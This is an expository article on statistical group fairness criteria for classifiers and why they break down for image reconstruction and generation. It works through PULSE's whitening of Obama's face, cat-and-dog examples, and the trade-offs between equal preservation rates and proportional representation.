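# Fairness definitions for AI systems that generate and reconstruct

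## Fairness criteria for classifiers and what reconstruction systems do

Group fairness criteria are statistical conditions for judging whether an automated system treats groups of people alike. The groups are defined by a sensitive attribute, such as race, sex, age or religion. Researchers wrote most of these criteria for classifiers, programs that assign each case to one of a few categories, such as "approve" or "refuse" for a loan application. Other programs produce a picture or a description of a person. Software that sharpens a blurred portrait, for example, produces a face that viewers will see as young or old, male or female, Black or white. The classifier criteria don't work for this kind of output, and most of the proposed replacements are partly based on them.

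### Three criteria for a classifier

Psychometricians were already debating similar fairness criteria for educational tests in the 1960s and 1970s. Dozens of versions now exist, which Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) reduce to three in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning. Let A be the sensitive attribute, D the decision on a loan (1 for approval, 0 for refusal) and T the true outcome (1 if the applicant would repay, 0 if not). Textbooks usually write Y for the outcome, but Y has another meaning in work on images.

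Independence, also called demographic parity, is the condition that D be statistically independent of A. For any two groups a and b,

P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b).

In words, the lender approves the same fraction of every group.

Separation is the condition that D be independent of A among people with the same true outcome:

P(D = 1 | T = t, A = a) = P(D = 1 | T = t, A = b), for t = 0 and t = 1.

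Equalized odds requires that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one in every group, and that the same holds among people who would default. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced this condition in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, along with a weaker version, equal opportunity, which covers only the people who would repay. Usage is loose, and Vologdin, Tao and Gilad (2026), in *Measuring Database Unfairness via Dependency Quantification Under Differential Privacy*, call the full condition "equality of opportunity".

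Sufficiency swaps the roles of decision and outcome. T must be independent of A among people who received the same decision:

P(T = 1 | D = d, A = a) = P(T = 1 | D = d, A = b), for d = 0 and d = 1.

An approval then carries the same information about repayment in every group, because approved applicants repay at the same rate in each. The same is true of a refusal.

A small example shows how much the three criteria differ. Suppose 100 people from group a and 100 from group b apply for loans, and 60 people in group a would repay but only 30 in group b would. Three lenders each satisfy a different criterion.

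| Criterion satisfied | Group | Approved | Repayers approved | Defaulters approved | Approved who repay | Refused who would have repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | a | 40 | 36 of 60 (60%) | 4 of 40 (10%) | 90% | 40% |
| | b | 40 | 24 of 30 (80%) | 16 of 70 (23%) | 60% | 10% |
| Separation | a | 52 | 48 of 60 (80%) | 4 of 40 (10%) | 92% | 25% |
| | b | 31 | 24 of 30 (80%) | 7 of 70 (10%) | 77% | 9% |
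| Sufficiency | a | 60 | 54 of 60 (90%) | 6 of 40 (15%) | 90% | 15% |
| | b | 20 | 18 of 30 (60%) | 2 of 70 (3%) | 90% | 15% |

Each lender fails the other two tests, and more careful lending would not generally cure this. Barocas and colleagues prove that when groups differ in their rate of good outcomes, any two of the criteria exclude each other outside special cases. The yes-or-no case takes only a little algebra. Let p be the fraction of a group who would repay, TPR the true positive rate (the share of repayers whom the lender approves) and FPR the false positive rate (the share of defaulters whom the lender approves). The approval rate in the group is

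TPR · p + FPR · (1 − p).

Separation fixes TPR and FPR across groups. If p differs, approval rates can then match only when TPR equals FPR, which means that the lender approves repayers and defaulters equally often and the decision is worthless. The share of approved applicants who repay is

TPR · p / (TPR · p + FPR · (1 − p)),

which for the second lender gives 0.48/0.52 in group a and 0.24/0.31 in group b. For a classifier that approves some repayers, these shares agree only if FPR is zero. Independence and sufficiency clash for a simpler reason. If two groups have the same approval rate, the same repayment rate among the approved and the same repayment rate among the refused, they have the same repayment rate overall, contrary to the assumption.

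One of the special cases is a lender with perfect foresight, who would approve exactly 60 people in group a and 30 in group b. These decisions satisfy separation and sufficiency but violate independence. Hardt and colleagues count this against independence, since a decision that matches what people go on to do can hardly be discriminatory. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026) still cites compatibility with perfect prediction as a reason to use separation where base rates differ.

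The other standard complaint about independence is that it constrains what share of each group a lender approves, but not which people. A lender could choose carefully in one group and carelessly in another. Real credit scores can produce a similar result. Barocas and colleagues used 2003 Federal Reserve data on the credit scores of 174,047 people and set a separate threshold for each racial group to equalize approval rates. The false positive rate was then more than three times as high among Black borrowers as among Asian borrowers. Bad loans also harm the borrowers, and repeated defaults give the group a bad record.

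Separation also has critics, who point out that the recorded outcome T may reflect past injustice, in which case equal error rates measured against T are weak evidence of fairness. Even if T is free of this problem, the most accurate possible risk score satisfies sufficiency and generally violates separation, so a lender that enforces separation may serve some groups worse than it could. Defenders reply that unequal error rates show which groups bear the harm of the classifier's mistakes.

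These criteria assume that each person belongs to one known group and that the system outputs a decision, which has no race or sex of its own. They also assume that everyone prefers the same outcome, as loan applicants from any group would rather get the loan. Separation and sufficiency also require a record of T for each person.

### Guessing a source from a degraded input

Image reconstruction, or restoration, covers several tasks with the same structure. Super-resolution turns a small, coarse image into a large, sharp one. Denoising removes random speckle, and inpainting fills in a missing region. Each task starts with an original image, the source x*. Some process of shrinking, blurring or masking turns x* into a degraded input y. The program receives y and no other information about x*, and returns a reconstruction x̂ (read "x-hat").

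Reconstruction is difficult because many sources could have produced the same y. *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) enlarges faces from 16 × 16 pixels to 1024 × 1024, so each input pixel corresponds to 4,096 output pixels. The number of sharp images consistent with a given input grows exponentially with the scale factor. A program built to minimise the average squared error per pixel returns the weighted average of all the candidates, which is blurry. A program built to return a realistic face has to choose one candidate, and so has to supply detail that y does not contain. That detail depends on the program's prior, the distribution of sources it assumes before any input arrives. If y does not determine skin tone or the shape of the eyes, the prior and the rule for choosing among candidates do.

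Generation from a text prompt differs from restoration because there is no x* to recover. *Perceptual Fairness in Image Restoration* (Ohayon, Elad and Michaeli, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "An image of a firefighter". Fairness in generation often means something like independence: the word "firefighter" should not determine the sex or ethnicity of the person drawn, and repeated requests should yield a mixture. In restoration, the input comes from a real person, and the aim is to preserve that person's attributes equally well for every group. *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2021) contrasts reconstruction with classification in lending, where the good outcome is the same for all applicants. The good outcome in reconstruction differs by group, since a good result for a woman is a picture of a woman and a good result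 for a man is a picture of a man.

### PULSE and the picture of Barack Obama

This problem gained wide attention through PULSE (Photo Upsampling via Latent Space Exploration), a super-resolution method from Duke University. PULSE needs no training of its own because it uses an existing face generator, StyleGAN, which NVIDIA researchers had trained on FFHQ, a collection of face photographs from Flickr. StyleGAN turns a list of 512 numbers, called a latent vector, into a sharp image of the face of a person who does not exist.

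PULSE searches among these vectors. It starts from a random one, has StyleGAN produce the face, shrinks that face to the size of the input and measures how far the shrunken version differs from y. Menon and colleagues call this difference the downscaling loss:

‖DS(G(z)) − y‖,

where z is the latent vector, G the generator and DS the shrinking operation, with the difference raised to a power in practice. The program adjusts z to reduce the loss, 100 times over, which takes about five seconds. Throughout, it keeps z on the surface of a sphere, because the random vectors used in StyleGAN's training lie almost entirely near such a surface and vectors from elsewhere tend to give unrealistic faces. The search succeeds when the loss falls below a small threshold.

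This procedure does not use the source x*. Menon and colleagues chose that deliberately. They consider an output correct if it is a realistic face that shrinks to y, whether or not it resembles the original. A white man's face that shrinks to the same pixels as a photograph of a Black man therefore counts as a complete success.

On 19 June 2020 a Twitter user called Bomze released an easy-to-run version of PULSE under the name Face Depixelizer. A day later another user posted its output for a low-resolution picture of Obama, which showed a white man. The Gradient preserves the posts and their dates. VICE's *This Image of a White Barack Obama Is AI's Racial Bias Problem* described the input as pixelated yet recognizable, which helps explain why the example was so striking. People who know Obama's face can use that knowledge to interpret the pixels, which PULSE could not do. Other cases soon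 followed. Faces generated from pictures of the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez looked white, according to The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can't)* (2020). VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* reported that the output for Muhammad Ali was a white man and that the output for Samuel L. Jackson had blond hair.

The Duke group agreed on PULSE's GitHub page that the program produced white faces much more often than faces of people of color. They called the bias "likely inherited from the dataset", but allowed for factors they did not know of. They also stressed that PULSE generates faces of imaginary people and cannot identify anyone.

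In a revised version of their paper, Menon and colleagues tested four explanations. The first was that restricting the search to a sphere excluded people of color, but changing the sphere's size made no apparent difference. The second was that the search missed suitable faces that StyleGAN could produce, but many fresh random starts made no apparent difference either. The third was that PULSE failed to find any match more often for some groups. On a racially balanced set of photographs, it found a match for 79.2 per cent of Black faces, 83.4 per cent of white faces and 90.2 per cent of Latino faces, a spread they judged too small to be the main cause. This test has a gap, which they partly acknowledge, because it records whether PULSE found a match but not whose face it found, so the Obama picture would pass. The remaining explanation was StyleGAN itself. They cited an earlier analysis in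 which 72.6 per cent of its generated faces were white and 10.1 per cent Black, and concluded that PULSE inherits this imbalance.

The artist Mario Klingemann disagreed. He used the same StyleGAN model, started the search from different random points, and got more varied faces from the same picture of Obama, several of them non-white. He told The Verge that probably millions of faces reduce to those pixels and that all are equally "correct". His result seems to conflict with the Duke group's report that random restarts changed nothing. But it consists of a few pictures of one man, and Klingemann himself warned against judging an algorithm from a few samples. It does show that StyleGAN could produce non-white faces that fit the input, so the prior alone did not determine the output.

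The larger quarrel began when the psychologist Brad Wyble tweeted that the image "speaks volumes about the dangers of bias in AI". Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that "ML systems are biased when data is biased" (Synced, 2020). He added that the same system, if trained on photographs from Senegal, would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, answered that she was sick of this framing and that "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." LeCun then said he had never meant that data was the only cause. He listed features, model architecture, training objective and deployment as other causes, but held that PULSE's bias clearly came from the data.

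Some of the objections to LeCun were technical. El Mahdi El Mhamdi, another researcher, argued in a post reproduced by The Gradient that a system trained on the entire American population would make almost everyone look white if it minimised average error, and perhaps fewer people if it minimised median error. He offered no experiment, and PULSE was designed to avoid that kind of averaging. Other critics cared less about the mechanism. Deborah Raji, who studies AI accountability, told The Verge that the failure to test for the problem was "astounding". The paper's original evaluation supports her criticism, since it used photographs of celebrities, almost 90 per cent of them white, and recorded no failures.

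A year later Jalal and colleagues gave the technical side of the quarrel a sharper form, with animals in place of people. Suppose that 80 per cent of sources are dogs and 20 per cent cats, and that the blur is heavy enough that no input is ever more than twice as likely to arise from a cat as from a dog. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the source was a dog is, for every possible input, at least

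0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 2) = 2/3.

If one source in five is a cat and the rest are dogs, a program that always picks the more probable species will return a dog every time. The prior in this example matches the population exactly, so the cats disappear because of the rule for choosing among candidates, not because of faulty data. LeCun still has a point, since the rule does this only because the prior is lopsided, and he had suggested equalising how often each category appears in training. When Jalal and colleagues ran PULSE on cats and dogs in these proportions, it turned most of the cats into dogs and hardly any dogs into cats. When cats were the majority, the pattern reversed.

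## Why independence fails when the output should carry the attribute

PULSE's worst results with cats and dogs fully satisfy independence, also called demographic parity. In one run, Jalal and colleagues gave PULSE a generator trained on 80 per cent cats and had it enlarge 625 pictures of 4 × 4 pixels, 500 of cats and 125 of dogs. It returned a cat every time. Independence requires only that the species of the output have no statistical connection with the species of the source, and by the same standard a program that gave everyone a white face would satisfy it for race.

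### From independence to guessing

The argument against independence is that, unlike in lending, the good outcome in reconstruction differs by group. If A is the group of the source and Â ("A-hat") is the group of the reconstruction, the good outcome for a member of group i is Â = i. Independence requires Â to have the same distribution whatever A is, so a system that satisfies it must reconstruct men as women at the same rate as it reconstructs women as women.

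Jalal and colleagues therefore call matching the attributes of input and output "fundamentally different from an independence condition". Ohayon and colleagues also distinguish preserving attributes from eliminating dependence on them.

A short calculation shows how much independence costs. Suppose that there are k groups and that every image belongs to exactly one of them. Under independence there are fixed numbers q₁, …, qₖ such that

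P(Â = j | A = i) = qⱼ for every i and j.

These numbers are the groups' shares of the output, so they add up to 1. The preservation rate of group i is the case where j equals i:

P(Â = i | A = i) = qᵢ.

The k preservation rates therefore also add up to 1, so their average is 1/k, or 50 per cent for two groups and 20 per cent for five. A program could do equally well by ignoring the photograph and picking a group at random with probabilities q₁ to qₖ. Changing these probabilities can raise the rate for one group only by lowering it for others.

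This average gives each group equal weight, whatever its size. Across individual pictures, PULSE got the species right in 500 of 625 cases, or 80 per cent, by preserving it for every cat and no dogs. Overall accuracy can be high under independence if one group is large enough.

The calculation also requires that the groups not overlap. If the groups are "women" and "adults", a program that always returns an adult woman preserves both groups completely. But the result still holds for any group paired with everyone outside it. Under independence, the share of women who stay women and the share of non-women who stay non-women add up to 1.

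### The older complaint about perfect classifiers

Critics such as Hardt and colleagues had already noticed a milder form of this problem in the lender with perfect foresight, whose decisions violate independence. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, worked out how many mistakes independence forces on a classifier. If 60 per cent of a group would repay and the lender approves 40 per cent, at least 20 per cent of its decisions in that group are wrong. In general the error rate in a group is at least the gap between the share who would repay, p, and the share approved. Independence makes the approved share the same number q in both groups, so

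error in a + error in b ≥ |pₐ − q| + |q − p_b| ≥ |pₐ − p_b|.

With repayment rates of 60 and 30 per cent, the two error rates must add up to at least 30 percentage points, so at least one group must have an error rate of 15 per cent or more. The lender in the earlier table who satisfied independence made mistakes on 28 per cent of group a and 22 per cent of group b, well above this minimum.

The bound reaches its maximum of 1 when the true label is the group itself, so that all members of one group have the label and no members of the other do. Zhao and Gordon point out that a classifier that always gives the same answer attains this bound, making no errors in one group and only errors in the other. PULSE gave the same answer for all 625 animals.

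The best defence of independence also doesn't apply to reconstruction. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) says the objection that independence rules out perfect predictors has force when the dependence between the truth and the attribute is "unobjectionable". In lending, people dispute whether this condition holds, because past injustice may have lowered a group's repayment rate. In reconstruction, the truth and the attribute are the same variable, such as the gender of the person in a photograph, so past injustice doesn't explain their correlation.

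### The three criteria when the label is the attribute

The usual set-up allows the sensitive attribute to be the thing predicted, and *Classification* treats it that way when explaining how easily browsing history reveals a person's sex. So let T = A and let the decision D be the group of the output, Â. Independence fails by the derivation above, and the other two criteria fail in opposite directions.

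Separation requires Â to be independent of A among cases with the same T. When T is "cat", A is also "cat", so there are no dogs to compare with the cats and the condition holds whatever the system does. Hardt and colleagues designed the criterion to let a prediction depend on A only through T, and when T is A this permits every possible dependence. Xu measures violations of separation by the conditional mutual information I(Â; A | T), the information Â provides about A once T is known. This is zero if T determines A. Xu calls this kind of case degenerate and adds an assumption that excludes it before proving when separation must reduce accuracy.

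Sufficiency requires T to be independent of A among cases with the same output. With T = A, the attribute has to be independent of itself. Let p be the probability that the source was a cat, given some output group. Independence means that the probability of "T is cat and A is cat" is p × p. But those are the same event, with probability p, so

p = p², which gives p = 0 or p = 1.

All outputs in a given group must therefore come from sources in a single group. No system can meet this requirement if some degraded inputs could have come from either a cat or a dog. Whichever species the system returns for such an input, it will return that species for both cats and dogs.

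Five imaginary systems, each given equal numbers of dogs and cats, show how little the criteria have to do with good reconstruction.

| System | Dogs preserved | Cats preserved | Independence | Separation | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns a dog | 100% | 0% | holds | holds | fails |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | holds | holds | fails |
| Right nine times in ten | 90% | 90% | fails | holds | fails |
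| Always right | 100% | 100% | fails | holds | holds |
| Always swaps the species | 0% | 0% | fails | holds | holds |

The system that is right nine times in ten does as well as anyone could hope with a blurred input, yet it satisfies only the criterion that every system satisfies. The system that swaps the species is always wrong but still meets sufficiency, because anyone who knows about the swap can infer the source's species perfectly from the output.

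These results are the extreme case of the conflicts between fairness criteria in lending. Those criteria conflict unless the groups have equal base rates, the decisions are worthless, or the predictions are perfect. When the label is the group itself, the base rate is 100 per cent in one group and zero in the other, so only worthless or perfect outputs can avoid the conflict.

### Applying independence to success

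A defender of independence can reply that all this applies the criterion to the wrong variable. Let S equal 1 if the reconstruction belongs to the same group as the source and 0 if it does not. Everyone who submits a photograph wants S = 1, so the good outcome is once again the same for all groups. Independence of S from A means that

P(S = 1 | A = i) = P(S = 1 | A = j) for all groups i and j.

In other words, preservation rates are equal, which is the condition that Jalal and colleagues call Representation Demographic Parity (RDP).

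There is a good theoretical case for applying independence to whether the reconstruction succeeds, rather than to the attribute it shows. In *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) assign a number to what each person gains or loses from a decision. They prove that independence amounts to equal average benefit across groups if a positive decision is worth the same to everyone, and so is a negative one. Reconstruction violates that condition when "the output shows a woman" counts as the positive decision, because that output benefits women and not men. Counting a successful reconstruction as the positive decision restores the condition.

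Independence can also fail in ordinary classification. Baumann and colleagues imagine an expensive cancer drug that causes serious side effects more often in a minority group. A patient treated without side effects loses nothing, an untreated patient loses 0.4 of a year of healthy life, and a patient treated with side effects loses 0.8. Treatment is then worthwhile only for patients with a better than even chance of avoiding side effects. If the hospital already treats all such patients, equalizing treatment rates would require it to treat minority patients whom the drug can be expected to harm, or to withhold treatment from majority patients whom it would help. *Fairness Through Counterfactual Utilities* (2021) similarly proposes measuring group fairness in general by what outcomes are worth. Earlier researchers had extended the classifier definitions to other areas by finding the closest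 mathematical equivalent, an approach that goes wrong when independence is applied to Â.

The reply preserves the idea that some rate should be equal across groups, and it gives a usable test for reconstruction. But it gives up the distinctive feature of independence, which a lender can satisfy without anyone asking who would have repaid, because success depends on whether the output matches the truth. The resulting condition is accuracy parity, the classifier criterion that the error rate be the same in every group, with the attribute as the label. Zhao and Gordon note that accuracy parity, unlike independence, still permits the perfect predictor when the label is the group, and *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) makes the same point about unequal base rates in general.

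The two versions of independence also conflict. The preservation rates add up to 1 if Â is independent of A, and they are equal if S is independent of A, so both versions can hold only if every rate is 1/k. Any system that preserves all groups equally and does better than guessing must therefore produce outputs whose group depends on the source's group. Anyone who defends independence for S and wants such a system has to give up independence for Â.

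Equal success is also a weak condition by itself. The system that always swaps cats and dogs satisfies it, with a success rate of zero for both. A rule that requires only equal outcomes is satisfied when everyone is equally badly off. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. Baumann and colleagues suggest other rules for these cases, such as choosing the system under which the worst-off group does best.

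### Sharpness, smiles and other features

A second objection is that a face has many features besides the one that defines the group. A program would be unfair if it returned sharp pictures of white people and blurry pictures of Black people, or if it made frowning women smile but left men's expressions unchanged. Neither fault necessarily affects preservation rates, and Jalal and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions ignore image quality.

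The argument against independence applies only to the attribute itself. Independence is still a reasonable demand for sharpness because everyone wants a sharp picture, just as every loan applicant wants a loan. The sharpness Q of the reconstruction should therefore have the same distribution in every group. This may be hard to achieve where one group's inputs are worse to begin with, but it does not conflict with the purpose of the system.

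Expression is different because the source photograph already shows it. Suppose that women smile in 70 per cent of the source photographs and men in 50 per cent. A faithful program will return smiles for a larger share of women than men, so it will again violate independence by being accurate. Separation handles this case well. If T is the expression in the source and D is the expression in the reconstruction, separation requires the program to preserve smiles at the same rate in every group, and to add them to unsmiling sources at the same rate in every group. These rates can now be compared because both men and women smile. The comparison is less informative for features such as beards, which are almost confined to one group, because the other group has too few examples.

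A generator can produce every group in exactly the right proportion and still reproduce some groups worse than others, as Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec (2026) prove in *Equalized Generative Treatment*. In their simplest example, the data are numbers, with one group below zero and an equally large group above. They fit bell curves to the data and rescale each side so that each group makes up half of the output. Several of these curves are equally far from the data overall, with a score of 1 on a standard measure of the distance between distributions. One of them scores about the same on both groups, but others score 0.02 on one group and 1.98 on the other, so nearly all the error falls on a single group. Vérine and colleagues therefore want generators to reproduce each group about equally well, in addition to following any rule about proportions.

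### Three sources of the right answer

How far the argument against independence applies depends on where the correct attribute comes from. In reconstruction, it comes from the source, even when the degraded input is too poor to reveal it. If a photograph of a dog is reduced to a single grey pixel, the pixel contains almost no information about species, but a cat is still the wrong answer. We can reasonably expect more errors when the input reveals so little, but that does not make them acceptable alternatives.

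In other cases, the prompt or the facts fix the attribute. A request for a woman running a company, or for a portrait of George Washington, has no source image, but the output can still get the sex or race wrong. The label is again the attribute, so the three criteria fail as they do in reconstruction. Once the output shows the right kind of person, the remaining task is to assess how it portrays them.

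A request for "a CEO in the United States" does not specify the sensitive attribute. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Be Generated?*, observe that an invented character has no true demographic identity, so no single output is an error. They examine thirteen classical fairness criteria and find that none can determine what the mix of outputs should be. Most assume an existing person whose group is known in advance, and many also need a true outcome. Fairness through unawareness, which forbids using the sensitive attribute as an input, holds automatically because the prompt does not contain it.

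Something like independence is reasonable for open prompts, because there is no individual whose attribute the system ought to preserve. As in the firefighter example, sex and race should not depend on the occupation. But this requirement does not specify what the mix of sexes and races should be. A generator that drew a white man for every occupation would satisfy it completely, just as PULSE satisfied independence by returning 625 cats.

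## Equal preservation rates versus proportional output

PULSE drew two different complaints. A person may submit a photograph and get back a face of another race, and a group that made up a fifth of the sources may almost disappear from the outputs as a whole. Jalal and colleagues wrote a separate definition of fairness for each complaint, and a third that compares the errors between each pair of groups. A system often cannot satisfy all three, and the choice depends largely on whether one measures errors by the number of people affected or by the fraction of each group affected.

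### The definitions

Let c₁, …, cₖ be the groups. Each group is a set of both people and images, so x* ∈ c₁ means the source belongs to group 1, and x̂ ∈ c₁ means the reconstruction does.

In this notation, Representation Demographic Parity (RDP), the requirement of equal preservation rates, is the condition that

P(x̂ ∈ cᵢ | x* ∈ cᵢ) = P(x̂ ∈ cⱼ | x* ∈ cⱼ) for all i and j.

If the groups are women and everyone else, women come out as women as often as non-women come out as non-women.

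Proportional Representation (PR) is the condition that

P(x̂ ∈ cᵢ) = P(x* ∈ cᵢ) for every i.

Each group has the same share of the outputs as it had of the sources.

Symmetric Pairwise Error (SPE) is the condition that

P(x̂ ∈ cᵢ, x* ∈ cⱼ) = P(x̂ ∈ cⱼ, x* ∈ cᵢ) for all i and j.

As many Black users come out white as white users come out Black, and the same goes for every other pair of groups.

The vertical bar in RDP means "given that", so RDP divides a group's successes by the size of that group. The comma in SPE means "and", so SPE compares shares of all users, which amounts to comparing numbers of people.

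Under all three definitions, an image either belongs to a group or does not. Ohayon and colleagues object that a reconstruction even slightly outside a group's set counts as completely wrong. Jalal and colleagues allow groups to overlap, but in the arguments below, every image is assumed to belong to exactly one group.

### From symmetric errors to proportional output

SPE implies PR. Jalal and colleagues state this without a proof, but it takes only one line. The outputs in group i come from sources in all the groups, so

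P(x̂ ∈ cᵢ) = Σⱼ P(x̂ ∈ cᵢ, x* ∈ cⱼ) = Σⱼ P(x̂ ∈ cⱼ, x* ∈ cᵢ) = P(x* ∈ cᵢ).

The middle step applies SPE to each pair, and the last step sums over all possible outcomes for a source from group i. If a group gains as many members from each other group as it loses to that group, its size stays the same.

With two groups, PR also implies SPE. Group 1 can only exchange members with group 2, so if its size has not changed, its losses and gains must match. With three groups, PR does not imply SPE, because the errors can form a cycle. A system that turns ten dogs into cats, ten cats into rabbits and ten rabbits into dogs satisfies PR but violates SPE for every pair.

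Neither condition requires the system to be accurate. *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods* (Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three groups of equal size, labelled white, Black and Asian. The system reconstructs every white face as white, every Black face as Asian and every Asian face as Black. It satisfies both PR and SPE, although its preservation rates are 100 per cent for white faces and zero for the other two groups.

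### The conflict when one group is a majority

Suppose that 80 per cent of sources belong to one group and 20 per cent to another, and that the system preserves both at the same rate r, as RDP requires. The majority's share of the outputs consists of the majority members whom the system preserved and the minority members whom it turned into majority members:

0.8r + 0.2(1 − r) = 0.2 + 0.6r.

The majority's share of the output stays at 80 per cent only if the preservation rate, r, is 100 per cent. It falls to 74 per cent when r is 90 per cent, and to 62 per cent when r is 70 per cent. Equal error rates shrink the majority's share because 10 per cent of a large group is more people than 10 per cent of a small one.

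Jalal and colleagues prove that RDP and PR conflict whenever one group's share p of the sources exceeds 1/2 and the degraded inputs do not always distinguish that group from the others. Some inputs could then have come from either a member of the majority or someone else. The system sees only the input, so whatever it returns will be wrong for one of them. At least one group therefore has a preservation rate below 1, and RDP requires all groups to have the same rate r < 1.

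The majority loses a share (1 − r)p of all users to other groups. The other groups together make up 1 − p of the sources, so their errors come to (1 − r)(1 − p). Even if every one of those errors lands in the majority group,

P(x̂ ∈ c₁) ≤ rp + (1 − r)(1 − p) < rp + (1 − r)p = p.

The strict inequality holds because 1 − p is smaller than p. The majority's share of the outputs is therefore below its share of the sources, which violates PR.

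The same argument applies to some cases in which the system can always recognise the majority. Suppose that 80 per cent of the sources are dogs, which remain recognisable after blurring, and the rest are cats and rabbits, which do not. The system will inevitably make errors on cats or rabbits, so RDP requires it to reconstruct some dogs incorrectly on purpose, which reduces the dogs' share of the outputs to below 80 per cent. This is the levelling-down problem again, because the added errors on dogs do not improve the results for cats or rabbits.

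When no group is a majority, it is arithmetically possible for all three conditions to hold at once. Suppose a system preserves 90 per cent of each group in a set of 100 sources, with 40 in group a, 30 in group b and 30 in group c. Its errors could swap two people each way between a and b, two each way between a and c, and one each way between b and c. Group a then has four errors and the others three each, and all the groups keep their size. Whether a real system could achieve this depends on which groups its inputs confuse. With two groups of equal size, PR guarantees RDP, because equal numbers of errors are then equal rates. For groups of other sizes, Jalal and colleagues show that changing the groups' weights in a system's prior can achieve RDP but cannot remove the conflict with PR.

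### Equal rates with one-sided errors

RDP can also distort the outputs when no group is a majority. In another example from Laszkiewicz and colleagues, there are k groups of equal size and the system preserves exactly half of each, which satisfies RDP. Whenever it makes an error on someone from outside group 1, it returns a member of group 1. Group 1's share of the outputs is then

k × (0.5 × 1/k) = 0.5,

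because half of the sources in every group, including group 1, come out in group 1. The errors on group 1 itself have to go elsewhere. If they spread evenly over the others, three equal groups produce outputs in shares of 50, 25 and 25 per cent. With seven groups, group 1 grows from 14 per cent of the sources to 50 per cent of the outputs, while each of the others falls from 14 to about 8 per cent.

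RDP does not rule this out because it constrains only how often errors happen, not which group the incorrect outputs fall into. A system would satisfy RDP if it reconstructed half of the users in every non-white group as white, and half of its white users as members of the other groups.

Researchers can sometimes correct for such distortions. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, describe how statisticians in the 1930s came to accept samples that include some groups more often than others, provided that the probabilities of inclusion are known and can serve as weights. A similar correction works for two groups with a known preservation rate r above one half. If s is the majority's share of the outputs, its share of the sources is

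p = (s − (1 − r)) / (2r − 1).

For s = 0.74 and r = 0.9, this gives 0.64/0.8, or 80 per cent. A researcher could therefore recover the true composition from outputs that violate PR, although someone only looking through the pictures could not.

### Counting people or comparing rates

Three hypothetical systems each reconstruct 1,000 portraits, 800 of people from a majority group and 200 of people from a minority group. Each system makes 100 errors, but the split between the two groups differs.

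| System | Majority shown as minority | Minority shown as majority | Majority preserved | Minority preserved | Minority share of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors on the minority | 0 | 100 | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| Equal counts (PR and SPE) | 50 | 50 | 94% | 75% | 20% |
| Equal rates (RDP) | 80 | 20 | 90% | 90% | 26% |

Almost everyone in this debate would reject the system that makes all its errors on the minority, so the dispute is about the other two. When two groups have equal numbers of errors, their error rates are inversely proportional to their sizes, so here the minority's error rate is four times the majority's. Jalal and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of symmetric errors.

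The moral view behind equal counts is that fairness means treating individuals equally, and therefore representing groups in proportion to their size. On this view, an error matters equally no matter who suffers it. Moving from equal counts to equal rates spares 30 members of the minority from errors, but 30 members of the majority suffer them instead. Those 30 people can fairly ask why their portraits should matter less because they belong to a larger group.

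The exchange is often worse than one for one. In the earlier example with heavily blurred cats and dogs, every input was at least twice as likely to come from a dog as from a cat. If the system returns cats instead of dogs for some of these inputs, it therefore gets at least two more dogs wrong, on average, for every extra cat it gets right. Equal counts already require some of these exchanges, since the most accurate system would return only dogs, and equal rates require more.

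The case for equal rates rests on the risk to each person who submits a photograph. Under equal counts, a minority user has a one in four chance of being reconstructed as a member of the other group, while a majority user has a one in sixteen chance. It doesn't help the minority user that 50 majority users will be reconstructed as members of the minority. Jalal and colleagues grant that individual users "may not be mollified" by hearing that the system represents many other members of their group. The statistician Stephan made a similar point about random sampling in 1939, writing that a promise of balance in the long run offers "little aid and comfort to the victim of a poor draw" (quoted in Chasalow and Levy).

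Both sides can therefore claim to treat individuals equally, one by giving every error the same weight and the other by giving every user the same chance of an error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* finds the same ambiguity in the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The tool's defenders and critics could both appeal to the principle of treating like cases alike, because they disagreed about which cases were alike.

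An unequal error rate is also weaker evidence of bias than it may appear. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman holds that unequal ratios of false positives to false negatives suggest unfairness but are not unfair in themselves, because they depend partly on how common the predicted trait is in each group. Similarly, the equal-counts system's fourfold gap follows from the sizes of the groups and would exist even if the designers cared equally about everyone. But a designer who knows about the gap and can reduce it still has to justify leaving it in place.

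### What oppressed groups are owed

The argument so far has concerned only the minority's size. Jalal and colleagues note that representing groups in proportion to their size conflicts with the idea that historically oppressed minorities should receive particular attention. The philosophers Lazar and Stone (2023) make that idea more exact in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*. They propose that a model is just only if nobody could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups "without a disproportionate decline" in its performance for advantaged ones.

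They give two reasons. The first is remedial. Medical research, computer vision and many other ways of representing the world already work better for people who are better off, partly because designers treat those people as the normal case. For example, camera settings that take light skin as normal make exam-monitoring software less reliable for people with darker skin. The second reason is forward-looking: people who build or endorse a model that works worse for a disadvantaged group help to sustain the injustice that produced it. Both reasons apply to a program that turns Black faces white.

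This principle supports equal rates over equal counts in many cases, but it differs from RDP. It protects groups because they are disadvantaged, and a disadvantaged group may be the majority, as Black South Africans were under apartheid. With equal counts of errors, such a group would have the lower error rate, and RDP would remove that advantage. The principle also does not aim at equality, so it avoids levelling down. If nothing more can be done for the disadvantaged group, it gives no reason to make anyone else's portrait worse. It may also favour going past equal rates if doing so helps the disadvantaged group and harms the others only slightly.

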